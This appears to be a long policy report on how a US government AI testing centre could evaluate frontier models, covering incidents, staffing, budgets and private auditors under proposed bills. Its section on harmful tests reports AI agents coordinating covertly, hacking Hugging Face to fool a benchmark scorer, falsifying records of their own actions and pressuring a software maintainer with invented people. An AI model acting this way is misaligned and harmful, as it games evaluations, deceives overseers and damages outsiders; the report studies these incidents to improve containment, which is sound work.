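- They can present the same task in different ways, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and look for differences that the difficulty of the task doesn't explain.
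- They can compare test scores with the model's performance in real work. A model that finds flaws for the company's engineers every day but fails an easier test needs another look.

Evaluators can also make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued past coding sessions. When the model had to judge which of two sessions was real, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase once the model was in use internally. The Center has no real sessions of its own, so it would need the company's.

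A UK AISI case study from April 2026 was also encouraging. According to Nexairi, a website that summarised it, models could not reliably tell the study's scenarios from real use.

Some faults will still appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed and staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A government evaluator should ask for reports of such incidents and add tests based on them.

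### When the test itself causes harm

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but while looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another through an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They broke into its servers, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

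This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment from the company. Their inquiry mostly covered July 7 to 13 and excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators wrote that no redaction affected anything important to their conclusions, except where noted.

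The incident also undermined the test as a measurement. When agents share solutions, their runs are not independent, so their scores don't show what one agent can do alone. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An evaluator who regrades transcripts therefore needs to know that the model couldn't edit them.

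Government testers had a serious incident of their own that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

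UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also disabled the companies' hacking filters. Both are common practices in tests of maximum ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. The behaviour began on July 25. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

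UK AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Anthropic paused some external hacking tests and did not give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It is unclear whether the incident was the reason, but companies have good reason to withhold their models from a government that can't contain its tests.

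When 26 House members formed an AI safety caucus in November, a co-chair cited the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had also broken out of test environments (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

The Center has helped write advice on preventing such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Together with the two July incidents, it suggests that a government test site needs at least:

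- a fresh environment for each run, which staff destroy afterwards, with no shared storage or accounts through which agents could communicate
- no internet access by default, and a short list of approved addresses behind a monitored gateway when a test requires it
- tasks that staff have confirmed are solvable, with instructions that state what the agent must not do
- monitoring during the run, and a way to stop every agent at once
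- records stored where agents can't reach them
- people who attack the containment before testing starts, and who check it again before testing resumes after an incident
- a rehearsed plan for telling affected outsiders, the model's developer and the rest of government.

These controls can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for that attacker. The site can restore some realism by supplying approved tools and simulated copies of websites, but someone has to build and update them. The practices are voluntary for both companies and the Center.

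## Staff, money, computing and secure facilities

Careful testing in a sealed environment, with people watching every run, takes staff and money, and the Center has little of either.

### What the Center has

For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress allowed the Center up to $10 million of the at least $55 million it provided for NIST's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Center also had a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan added about $5 million a year, bringing the Center's 2026 funding to up to about $15 million.

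The loan explains why two comparisons with UK AISI seem to conflict. In mid-2026 Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the Center's funding. In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the Center's funding at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer counted the loan, which brought the Center's funding to $15 million, while the AP counted only the other $10 million. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

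The AP's ratio better reflects the Center's current position, because the loan was meant to last only until September. A loan may also have to be repaid. According to the House Science Committee, Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment to H.R. 9363 on reimbursing loans but withdrew it.

The Center's size is harder to establish. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, but gives no number for either. The budget does set a rough limit. The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, estimates that a technical employee costs the Center about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that price $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the Center bought nothing else, and $10 million would pay for about 28. (Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the total.)

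Transformer describes the Center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But the office is so small that one resignation can leave it with nobody who knows how to do a particular job. The AP has reported departures from the Center, and in October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House.

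### The skills a testing team needs

Every test depends on machine-learning engineers, who get the model running, connect it to tools, fine-tune it and work out whether a low score reflects the model or a broken set-up. Attackers, who look for jailbreaks and prompt injections, need a different temperament. One good attacker can matter more than a dozen average ones. In one competition, single individuals supplied whole families of attacks.

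Cyber operators know which steps of a real intrusion are difficult, so they can tell whether a model that writes an exploit has removed an obstacle or just saved a few hours. Biologists and chemists make the same judgment about laboratory work. Statisticians should join before testing starts, because they can't fix a badly planned count afterwards. Some of these people need security clearances for classified tests. The team also needs managers, lawyers and people to run the computers. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, roughly the ratio at UK AISI and METR.

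The Center doesn't have to employ all the specialists it needs. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the Center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Outside specialists are a sensible source of tests that the Center will reuse. They are less useful when a company delivers a model and wants an answer in two weeks. The Center also still needs someone on staff who can tell whether a contractor's chemistry test is good.

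### Pay, delay and conflicts of interest

The top salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. Frontier companies often pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. IFP concludes that the Center would have to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than that maximum, and notes that NIST already has special posts for senior scientists that allow this. Some people will accept lower pay for public service or for access to secrets that no company has. They are less likely to accept it for a job that may not last. The White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

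Hiring is also slow. An ordinary federal appointment commonly takes three months or more, and a top-secret clearance can add many more months. By then the company may have replaced the model that needed testing. The Center therefore needs to have the right people in place, with clearances, before it knows which models it will test.

The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings and formal waivers. An engineer who still owns a large block of Anthropic shares can't assess Anthropic's model and may be barred from assessing a close rival's model too. This conflict can last, because shares in a private company can take a long time to sell. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials off matters involving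 a former employer for a year, unless an ethics officer agrees. If the Center's only two good jailbreakers both came from OpenAI, it may have nobody to red-team OpenAI's next model.

A tester might go easy on a likely future employer without breaking any rule. Officials negotiating for a job with a company must stay off that company's matters, but hoping for a job doesn't count as negotiating. Banning testers from moving to the companies altogether would drive away many of the people the Center most needs. The Center would probably do better to put at least two testers with different past employers on each model, publish its rules on shareholdings, and keep test records that a colleague can check.

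### An illustrative budget

Suppose the Center tests 24 releases a year. It examines each in three risk areas, such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and puts four people on each area for four weeks. (The four weeks match the 20 business days in the European code of practice.) The labour comes to:

24 releases × 3 areas × 4 people × 4 weeks = 1,152 person-weeks

If each person has 44 working weeks a year after leave, holidays and training, the Center needs about 26 full-time staff. At $300,000 each, including benefits and office costs, they cost just under $8 million.

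All these inputs are assumptions, and the total is very sensitive to them.

| Assumptions | Full-time staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 26 | $7.9 million |
| One week per area instead of four | 7 | $2.0 million |
| Half the releases are minor updates that need a quarter of the work | 16 | $4.9 million |
| Five risk areas instead of three | 44 | $13.1 million |
| 48 releases instead of 24 | 52 | $15.7 million |
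| 36 releases, four areas, six people for six weeks | 118 | $35.3 million |

The last row changes each input by no more than half, but the cost more than quadruples because the inputs are multiplied together. The cheapest row roughly matches the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Center can save the most money by choosing which releases to test fully.

The average also understates the staff needed in busy months. In the starting case, each release occupies 12 people for four weeks, so three releases at once need 36 people, more than the whole staff. If companies released models at random times, three or more tests would overlap about 28% of the time. Real launches may bunch together more, since companies react to one another. During such overlaps, the Center would have to hire extra people, shorten some tests, or ask companies to wait.

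The $7.9 million covers only the people who test models, not computing, contractors, research on new tests, or secure buildings. In its own estimate, IFP adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing. Adding the same percentages here would bring the $7.9 million to about $10.2 million, slightly more than the Center's whole appropriation, leaving nothing for the standards it helps write or the Chinese models it studies.

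AI agents can reduce the weeks each area takes by doing some of the work, such as writing attack prompts and sorting transcripts. But testers also have more to look for as agents improve, and someone has to check the agents' work. Budgeting for large savings before the Center has measured them would be unwise.

### Two costed proposals

In 2026, IFP estimated the cost of the people, computing and programmes the Center would need for each duty the administration had given it. A limited Center, at $26 million a year, would run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but would leave many secondary duties undone. A fully equipped Center would cost $84 million.

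In the larger version, $24.6 million would go to building tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running tests, $10.2 million to sharing findings, international standards and work with industry, and $3.5 million to bringing AI experts into government. Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing account for the rest. At $350,000 per person, the four sums would pay for about 150 people. The $13.7 million for monitoring and running tests is the closest match to the illustrative budget and would pay for about 39 people.

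The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published a more ambitious plan in 2025, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. Its 80 to 150 technical staff would test models, do basic research on AI security, and warn the President directly in an emergency. The plan includes a highly secure computing site, which explains most of the difference in start-up cost. IFP's budget shares imply less than $6 million a year for computing, far too little to build a similar site.

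| | Cost per year | Cost to set up | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center in fiscal 2026 | about $15 million, including the loan | – | Current testing and research |
| IFP, limited | $26 million | – | Core tests and basic standards |
| IFP, equipped | $84 million | – | All the duties the administration has assigned |
| FAS | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | Testing, research, emergency warnings and a secure computing site |

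IFP notes that its $84 million estimate is on a par with the budgets of similar organisations. This comparison gives the estimate less support than it seems to, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as a guide. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. But testing a model costs about the same in both countries, so there is little reason for the budget to grow with the size of the government.

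One of IFP's assumptions probably makes its estimate too low. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so the Center could later move the engineers who build them to other work. That may be true of some tests, but security tests have to keep up with new attacks, as the Center's hijacking study showed, and benchmarks become too easy as models improve. If the team stopped building tests after the first few years, it would be testing models against old attacks. On the other hand, IFP's larger figure includes a lot of work that has little to do with judging a company's red-team results, such as international standards.

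For that narrower job, a budget close to IFP's limited version looks like a reasonable start. It would pay for the 26 testers in the starting case and leave money for computing, engineers to write new tests, and some spare capacity when launches overlap. It wouldn't pay for the 118 testers in the last row of the illustrative budget. Testing every release at that depth would cost closer to $84 million.

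### The money and hiring clauses of H.R. 9363

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year, twice the Center's fiscal 2026 appropriation but less than IFP's limited version. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual rules on appointment and pay. Their basic pay could go as high as the Vice President's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. That wouldn't match a frontier company's offer, but it is about half as much again as the ordinary maximum, and skipping the usual appointment process should save time. (Candidates for secret work would still wait for their clearances.)

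The Secretary could appoint no more than 15 people in this way. That would be more than half of the staff in the illustrative starting case, but only a tenth of an office of 150, where many team leaders would have to accept ordinary pay. The cap saves little money, since paying 15 people at the higher maximum adds only about $1.5 million a year. A better argument for the cap is that appointments outside the normal rules are easier to give to friends and political allies. Congress could guard against that by requiring published qualifications and an outside technical panel, and then allow more of these appointments.

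The cap also has a drafting problem. In the House Science Committee text, the 15-person limit applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the Secretary's general power to appoint the Center's staff. Read literally, the text might limit the whole Center to 15 new appointments. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, since members discussed the limit as applying to technical experts. Replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would fix the problem.

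The bill's five-year sunset would also end the special hiring power. Someone considering the job in the fourth year couldn't be sure the pay arrangement would continue. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting the terms of anyone already hired.

In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered one amendment to authorize $100 million a year and another to remove the cap on experts, but he withdrew both. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the Center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but didn't want the sum to endanger the bill's progress.

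Transformer's sources gave a more practical reason, which was that a procedural rule stops bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the Center was $20 million. The two explanations are compatible, because Obernolte could argue publicly for $100 million even though a bill authorizing that much would have broken the rule. The committee did add to the Center's workload without raising the authorized sum. It approved an amendment requiring the Center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

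After the committee's unanimous vote, the bill still had to pass the House and the Senate. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The fiscal 2027 budget

The Center's money for this year depends on the appropriations acts, whatever happens to the bill. The President asked Congress to increase the Center's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation, shows it rising from $11 million to $28 million, mostly for testing commercial AI systems and studying Chinese ones. IFP puts the request at $27 million. At a January hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Obernolte that the Center could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

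The President's request exceeds the $20 million that H.R. 9363 would authorize. If the bill passed unchanged, a House member could object to an appropriation above that amount, which might make it harder to fund the request in full. Obernolte's higher figure would avoid this problem, as would authorizing "such sums as may be necessary", which Congress often does instead of specifying an amount.

The rest of NIST faces cuts. The House committee's bill would cut its laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, and the President's request was almost as low. The Center borrows skills and services from those laboratories, so it could lose some of their help even if it gains staff of its own. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, slightly more than the House bill excluding local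 projects, but doesn't specify the Center's share.

The two chambers have not agreed. A stopgap law is funding the government until December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Agencies under a stopgap generally continue at the previous year's rate, which for the Center means about $10 million a year without the loan. Another stopgap would extend that rate. The Center can hardly make job offers if it doesn't know in December whether it will have $10 million or $28 million for the year.

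The Commerce Department could provide some money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests moving it from NIST's laboratory account, where managers have some freedom over spending, or using a departmental fund for one-off expenses, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year. That fund would suit computers better than salaries. IFP and FAS also favour a NIST Foundation, a charity that could accept private donations for work such as fellowships. Congress would have to create the foundation, which should be careful about donations from AI companies because a tester shouldn't depend on gifts from the companies it tests.

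### Secure computing and the Energy Department

Most tests don't need a government computer. The Center can test a closed model on the company's servers, and it rented cloud servers to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. It needs its own secure site mainly when a test combines a company's weights with secrets the company mustn't see, such as questions about nuclear weapons design. In that case, neither side can safely send its material to the other.

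FAS thinks 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such a site, which is few by the industry's standards. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 model. Securing the site would be harder than supplying the chips. FAS wants its core to have no connection to outside networks and to withstand attack by a foreign state, a standard that it says existing data centres don't meet. If the Center hosted frontier model weights somewhere less secure, it would become an attractive target for theft. Construction would take years, and by then the models might need more chips than FAS assumed.

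The Energy Department already has classified computers, weapons scientists and staff with clearances. FAS proposes using the department's laboratories from the start, first as a temporary site for sensitive tests and later as extra capacity. IFP also expects the Center to build its tests for nuclear, chemical and biological risks with other departments. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the Center into the Energy, Defense or State Department. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting growth conflicts with a tester's duty to report bad news. H.R. 9363 would permit, but not require, a study of moving the Center, and only to another part of Commerce.

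Moving the Center to another agency would solve some problems and create others. The Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so it has commercial ties too. Its laboratory staff know a great deal about weapons but probably less about jailbreaking a consumer product. Because much of the department's work is secret, staff may also classify results that the public could safely read. Defence agencies have excellent hackers, but they also collect software flaws for their own operations, which gives them a reason not to report every flaw to the company that could fix it. Companies with customers abroad may be reluctant to give such an agency an unreleased model. Any move would also delay the Center's work while staff changed employers and lawyers rewrote its agreements with five companies.

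Dividing the work is probably better than moving the office. The Center would keep the engineers, attackers and statisticians, deal with the companies, and run every test that doesn't involve secrets. The Energy laboratories would supply weapons experts and host the few tests that need both secrets and model weights. This would be much cheaper than a new site, and Congress could see how often such tests are necessary before it pays for a site.

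The arrangement's one serious weakness is that the laboratories will put their own work first. Federal agencies can buy services from one another, but the Center would need money to do this and a written agreement that reserves named experts and computing time for use at short notice. Without the agreement, the Center could lose the first three weeks of a four-week test waiting for staff or computers.

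## Relying on private auditors and checking their work

Testing every frontier release in depth would take far more people than the Center has or H.R. 9363 would fund. Congress could instead have private auditors assess the companies and the government assess the auditors. Financial auditing in the United States already works this way. An accounting firm audits a listed company's books at the company's expense, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator Congress created in 2002, inspects a sample of the firm's audits.

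An auditor who depends on a company for fees may go easy on it. The White House's voluntary pact with AI companies, the main House bill and a draft that Anthropic has circulated all rely on private auditors, but they deal with that risk very differently.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Center, did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord's commitments, under which each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge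 of the results.

The auditor has the narrow job of assessing whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that the company with 300 failed attempts ran its tests on schedule and reported them to the board, without checking whether the testers were skilled.

The Accord had no dates until the White House announced some on December 3. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for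 external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader than the Accord's wording, and it is unclear which version a company has to satisfy.

The bigger gap is that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify that they work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from formal qualifications, but the criticism is right, because the clause on auditors addresses these three points only with the word "independent".

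A company that hires a poor auditor, or none, faces no penalty. Duball found no enforcement mechanism for the commitments (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the signatories wrote in the Accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

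Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the December deadline by naming evaluators who already work in their offices. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond what the Accord requires, but a competitor could meet the same commitment with a week of interviews.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to use licensed auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over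 the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, a developer's duties grow with its size.

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | None required, but it must publish a report with each new model |
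| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | The same, but with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company has to meet both financial thresholds to count as very large. A well-funded newcomer with $1 billion in revenue could therefore spend $20 billion on a very capable model and never need an IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

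The annual auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. The IVO judges whether the framework, the monitoring and the safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. If a framework requires only one afternoon of red-teaming, a company that does that much passes the annual audit, but a competent IVO should object that the requirement is too weak.

The bill defines "good enough" precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A red-team result can put an upper limit on how often an attack is likely to succeed, but it can't show how much weight to give faster drug research against a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack. The IVO would therefore have to help decide whether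 to approve a model as well as assess the evidence, and a lenient IVO could justify approving almost any model by assuming large benefits.

The access rules are strong. The company must give the IVO access to any unredacted records, staff and systems the IVO reasonably needs. Security rules must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. An IVO assessing the 300 attempts could get the transcripts and presumably a version of the model without safeguards, although the bill doesn't mention model versions.

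The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company would have no official chance to negotiate the wording beforehand. The company would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge them. The company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. If the IVO later found that a favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. Any imminent catastrophic risk would have to be reported within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

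The conflict-of-interest rules are less complete. A company may pay its annual auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no equivalent fee rule and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. But the company chooses its own IVO, and nothing in that section stops it from choosing another after a harsh report.

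The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that misled the government about its methods, failed to follow them in an important way, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and the company ignored an adequate fix. This exception encourages IVOs to report problems, but perhaps too many of them. An IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

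An IVO has little to lose apart from its licence. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day apply to developers, not IVOs. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless someone can prove that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is a sensible reason for the immunity, since a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But it means the whole system depends on the government being willing to take licences away.

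### Anthropic's draft and the Illinois law

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would also require outside evaluators but wouldn't license them. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators would register and certify their own fitness, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

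The lighter design would let evaluators start sooner, and an administration that disliked an evaluator's findings couldn't punish the evaluator by withdrawing its licence. Anthropic has reason to worry about political decisions after the export controls on its own models. But Congress could use licensing to keep out unqualified auditors and still limit political interference with clear criteria and a right of appeal. Hashim is very critical of the draft but thinks its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment improve on the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has suggested that future proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

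Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, requires an audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets, so the federal system would probably replace the Illinois audit. The federal annual audit would be due within a year of enactment, but assessment by an IVO could come much later.

### Whether paid auditors go easy on their clients

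The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator in 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the readings (back-checks). In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

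Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

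The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two good red teams may honestly disagree about a model, and the model may have changed by the time the second team arrives. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do one another's work. If only two firms can test a model's biology capabilities and one has just worked for a rival developer, random assignment achieves little. The experiment also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show whether AI regulators could leave out random assignment and still get most of the benefit.

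Today's AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors. Many are nonprofits whose staff joined because they worry about AI. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR publicly disagreed with part of an Anthropic risk report. These two are good evidence that an evaluator can stay honest while depending on a company for access. But once the law requires every large developer to hire an auditor, other firms will enter the market to make money, and developers will be free to hire them.

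Back-checks would help, but how many the government needs depends on the market. Suppose an auditor's whole business is worth V, and one client accounts for C of that. If the auditor reports a serious fault, it loses the client and keeps V − C. If it hides the fault, it keeps V unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, which costs it everything. Let d be the chance that the government finds out. Hiding the fault is then worth (1 − d) × V on average, and honesty pays better when:

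d > C / V

The chance of detecting a hidden fault has to be greater than the client's share of the auditor's business. That means more than 5% for an auditor with 20 equal clients and more than 33% for an auditor with three. If a re-test exposes 70% of hidden faults, the government would need to re-test about 7% of the first auditor's findings and about 48% of the second's.

IVOs would be more like the second auditor, because so few companies are very large developers. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, and an honest auditor won't always lose the client, so real auditors may need less checking than it suggests. If the company can't dismiss the auditor, C is close to zero and even occasional re-tests are a real deterrent.

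Financial auditing shows that audits can be deficient even under a strong regulator. In 2024, 39% of the audits the PCAOB inspected had serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate was 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These rates overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

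Still, these failures occurred in a profession with detailed standards, long training and legal limits on the other services it can sell to audit clients. AI auditing has very little of this, so the first inspections of IVOs might well find more problems. The PCAOB has its figures only because it inspects auditors routinely, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for routine inspections. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. That could become a system of back-checks, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any.

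Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill would have companies and IVOs keep the material supporting each assessment for five years. But that rule can't help inspectors if a company never recorded something, such as its testers' hours.

### Methods, talent and the licensing office

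The best argument for IVOs is that they could improve their tests without waiting for Congress. An applicant for a licence would propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. When someone invents a better attack, an IVO could start using it within weeks. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes this and wants verifiers to compete. Competition should help if they compete on finding faults, but if companies choose their own IVOs, they may prefer the one that finds the fewest.

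IVOs would also let companies share scarce experts. One team of virologists could work on several companies' models. The bill also allows an IVO to subcontract specialised work, though the IVO remains responsible for it. IVOs could pay experts more than the government can, and AI companies, not taxpayers, would presumably cover most of the cost.

Few organisations could audit AI companies' red-teaming today, and the teams that METR and Apollo Research have placed inside companies are small. Continually assessing half a dozen companies would occupy much of the field, and some evaluators might fail the independence test because of past funding or close ties to a company. Accounting and consulting firms could supply more people, but most would first need to learn how to attack a model.

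The office that grants the licenses may be the weakest part of the plan. It has to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, license the IVOs and read their reports. Yet the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single definition and authorizes no money or special hiring for it. The only fee the Under Secretary may charge covers the cost of registering developers. An earlier draft, from June, authorized $100 million a year for three years. The bill also gives no role to the Center, whose staff are among the few federal employees qualified to judge red-team methods.

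An under-equipped office could delay the whole system. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year of the office issuing its first licence, so the duty never begins if the office licenses nobody. Even if the regulations arrive on time and the office issues the first licence immediately afterwards, the duty might not take effect until about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could take another six months.

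The test for a licence could cause delay. To license an auditor, the Under Secretary must find every part of its plan adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. But an auditor can only find faults and can't make a company fix them. The Under Secretary might therefore apply the test strictly and reject every applicant, or carelessly treat it as a formality.

### A clearinghouse

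FAS has proposed a clearinghouse, an office that would act as an intermediary between the companies and the evaluators. If the office only collects and shares reports, it would make auditors easier to compare, but each company would still choose and pay its own. If it also collects the fees and assigns the work, it would work much like the central fund in Gujarat. A standard access contract would also help small evaluators avoid months of negotiation with each company.

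Someone would still have to decide which evaluators are good enough to join, so a clearinghouse would need something like the FRONTIER Act's licences. But the Center could start a voluntary clearinghouse without waiting for the Act, if a few companies agreed, and find out whether assigning auditors works in such a small market.

### What the government would still have to do

Private auditors could do most of the testing, but the government would have to do some of the work itself:

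- License the auditors, and test them first. The licensing office could give each applicant a model with known weaknesses and count how many it finds. This would tell the office more than a written plan.
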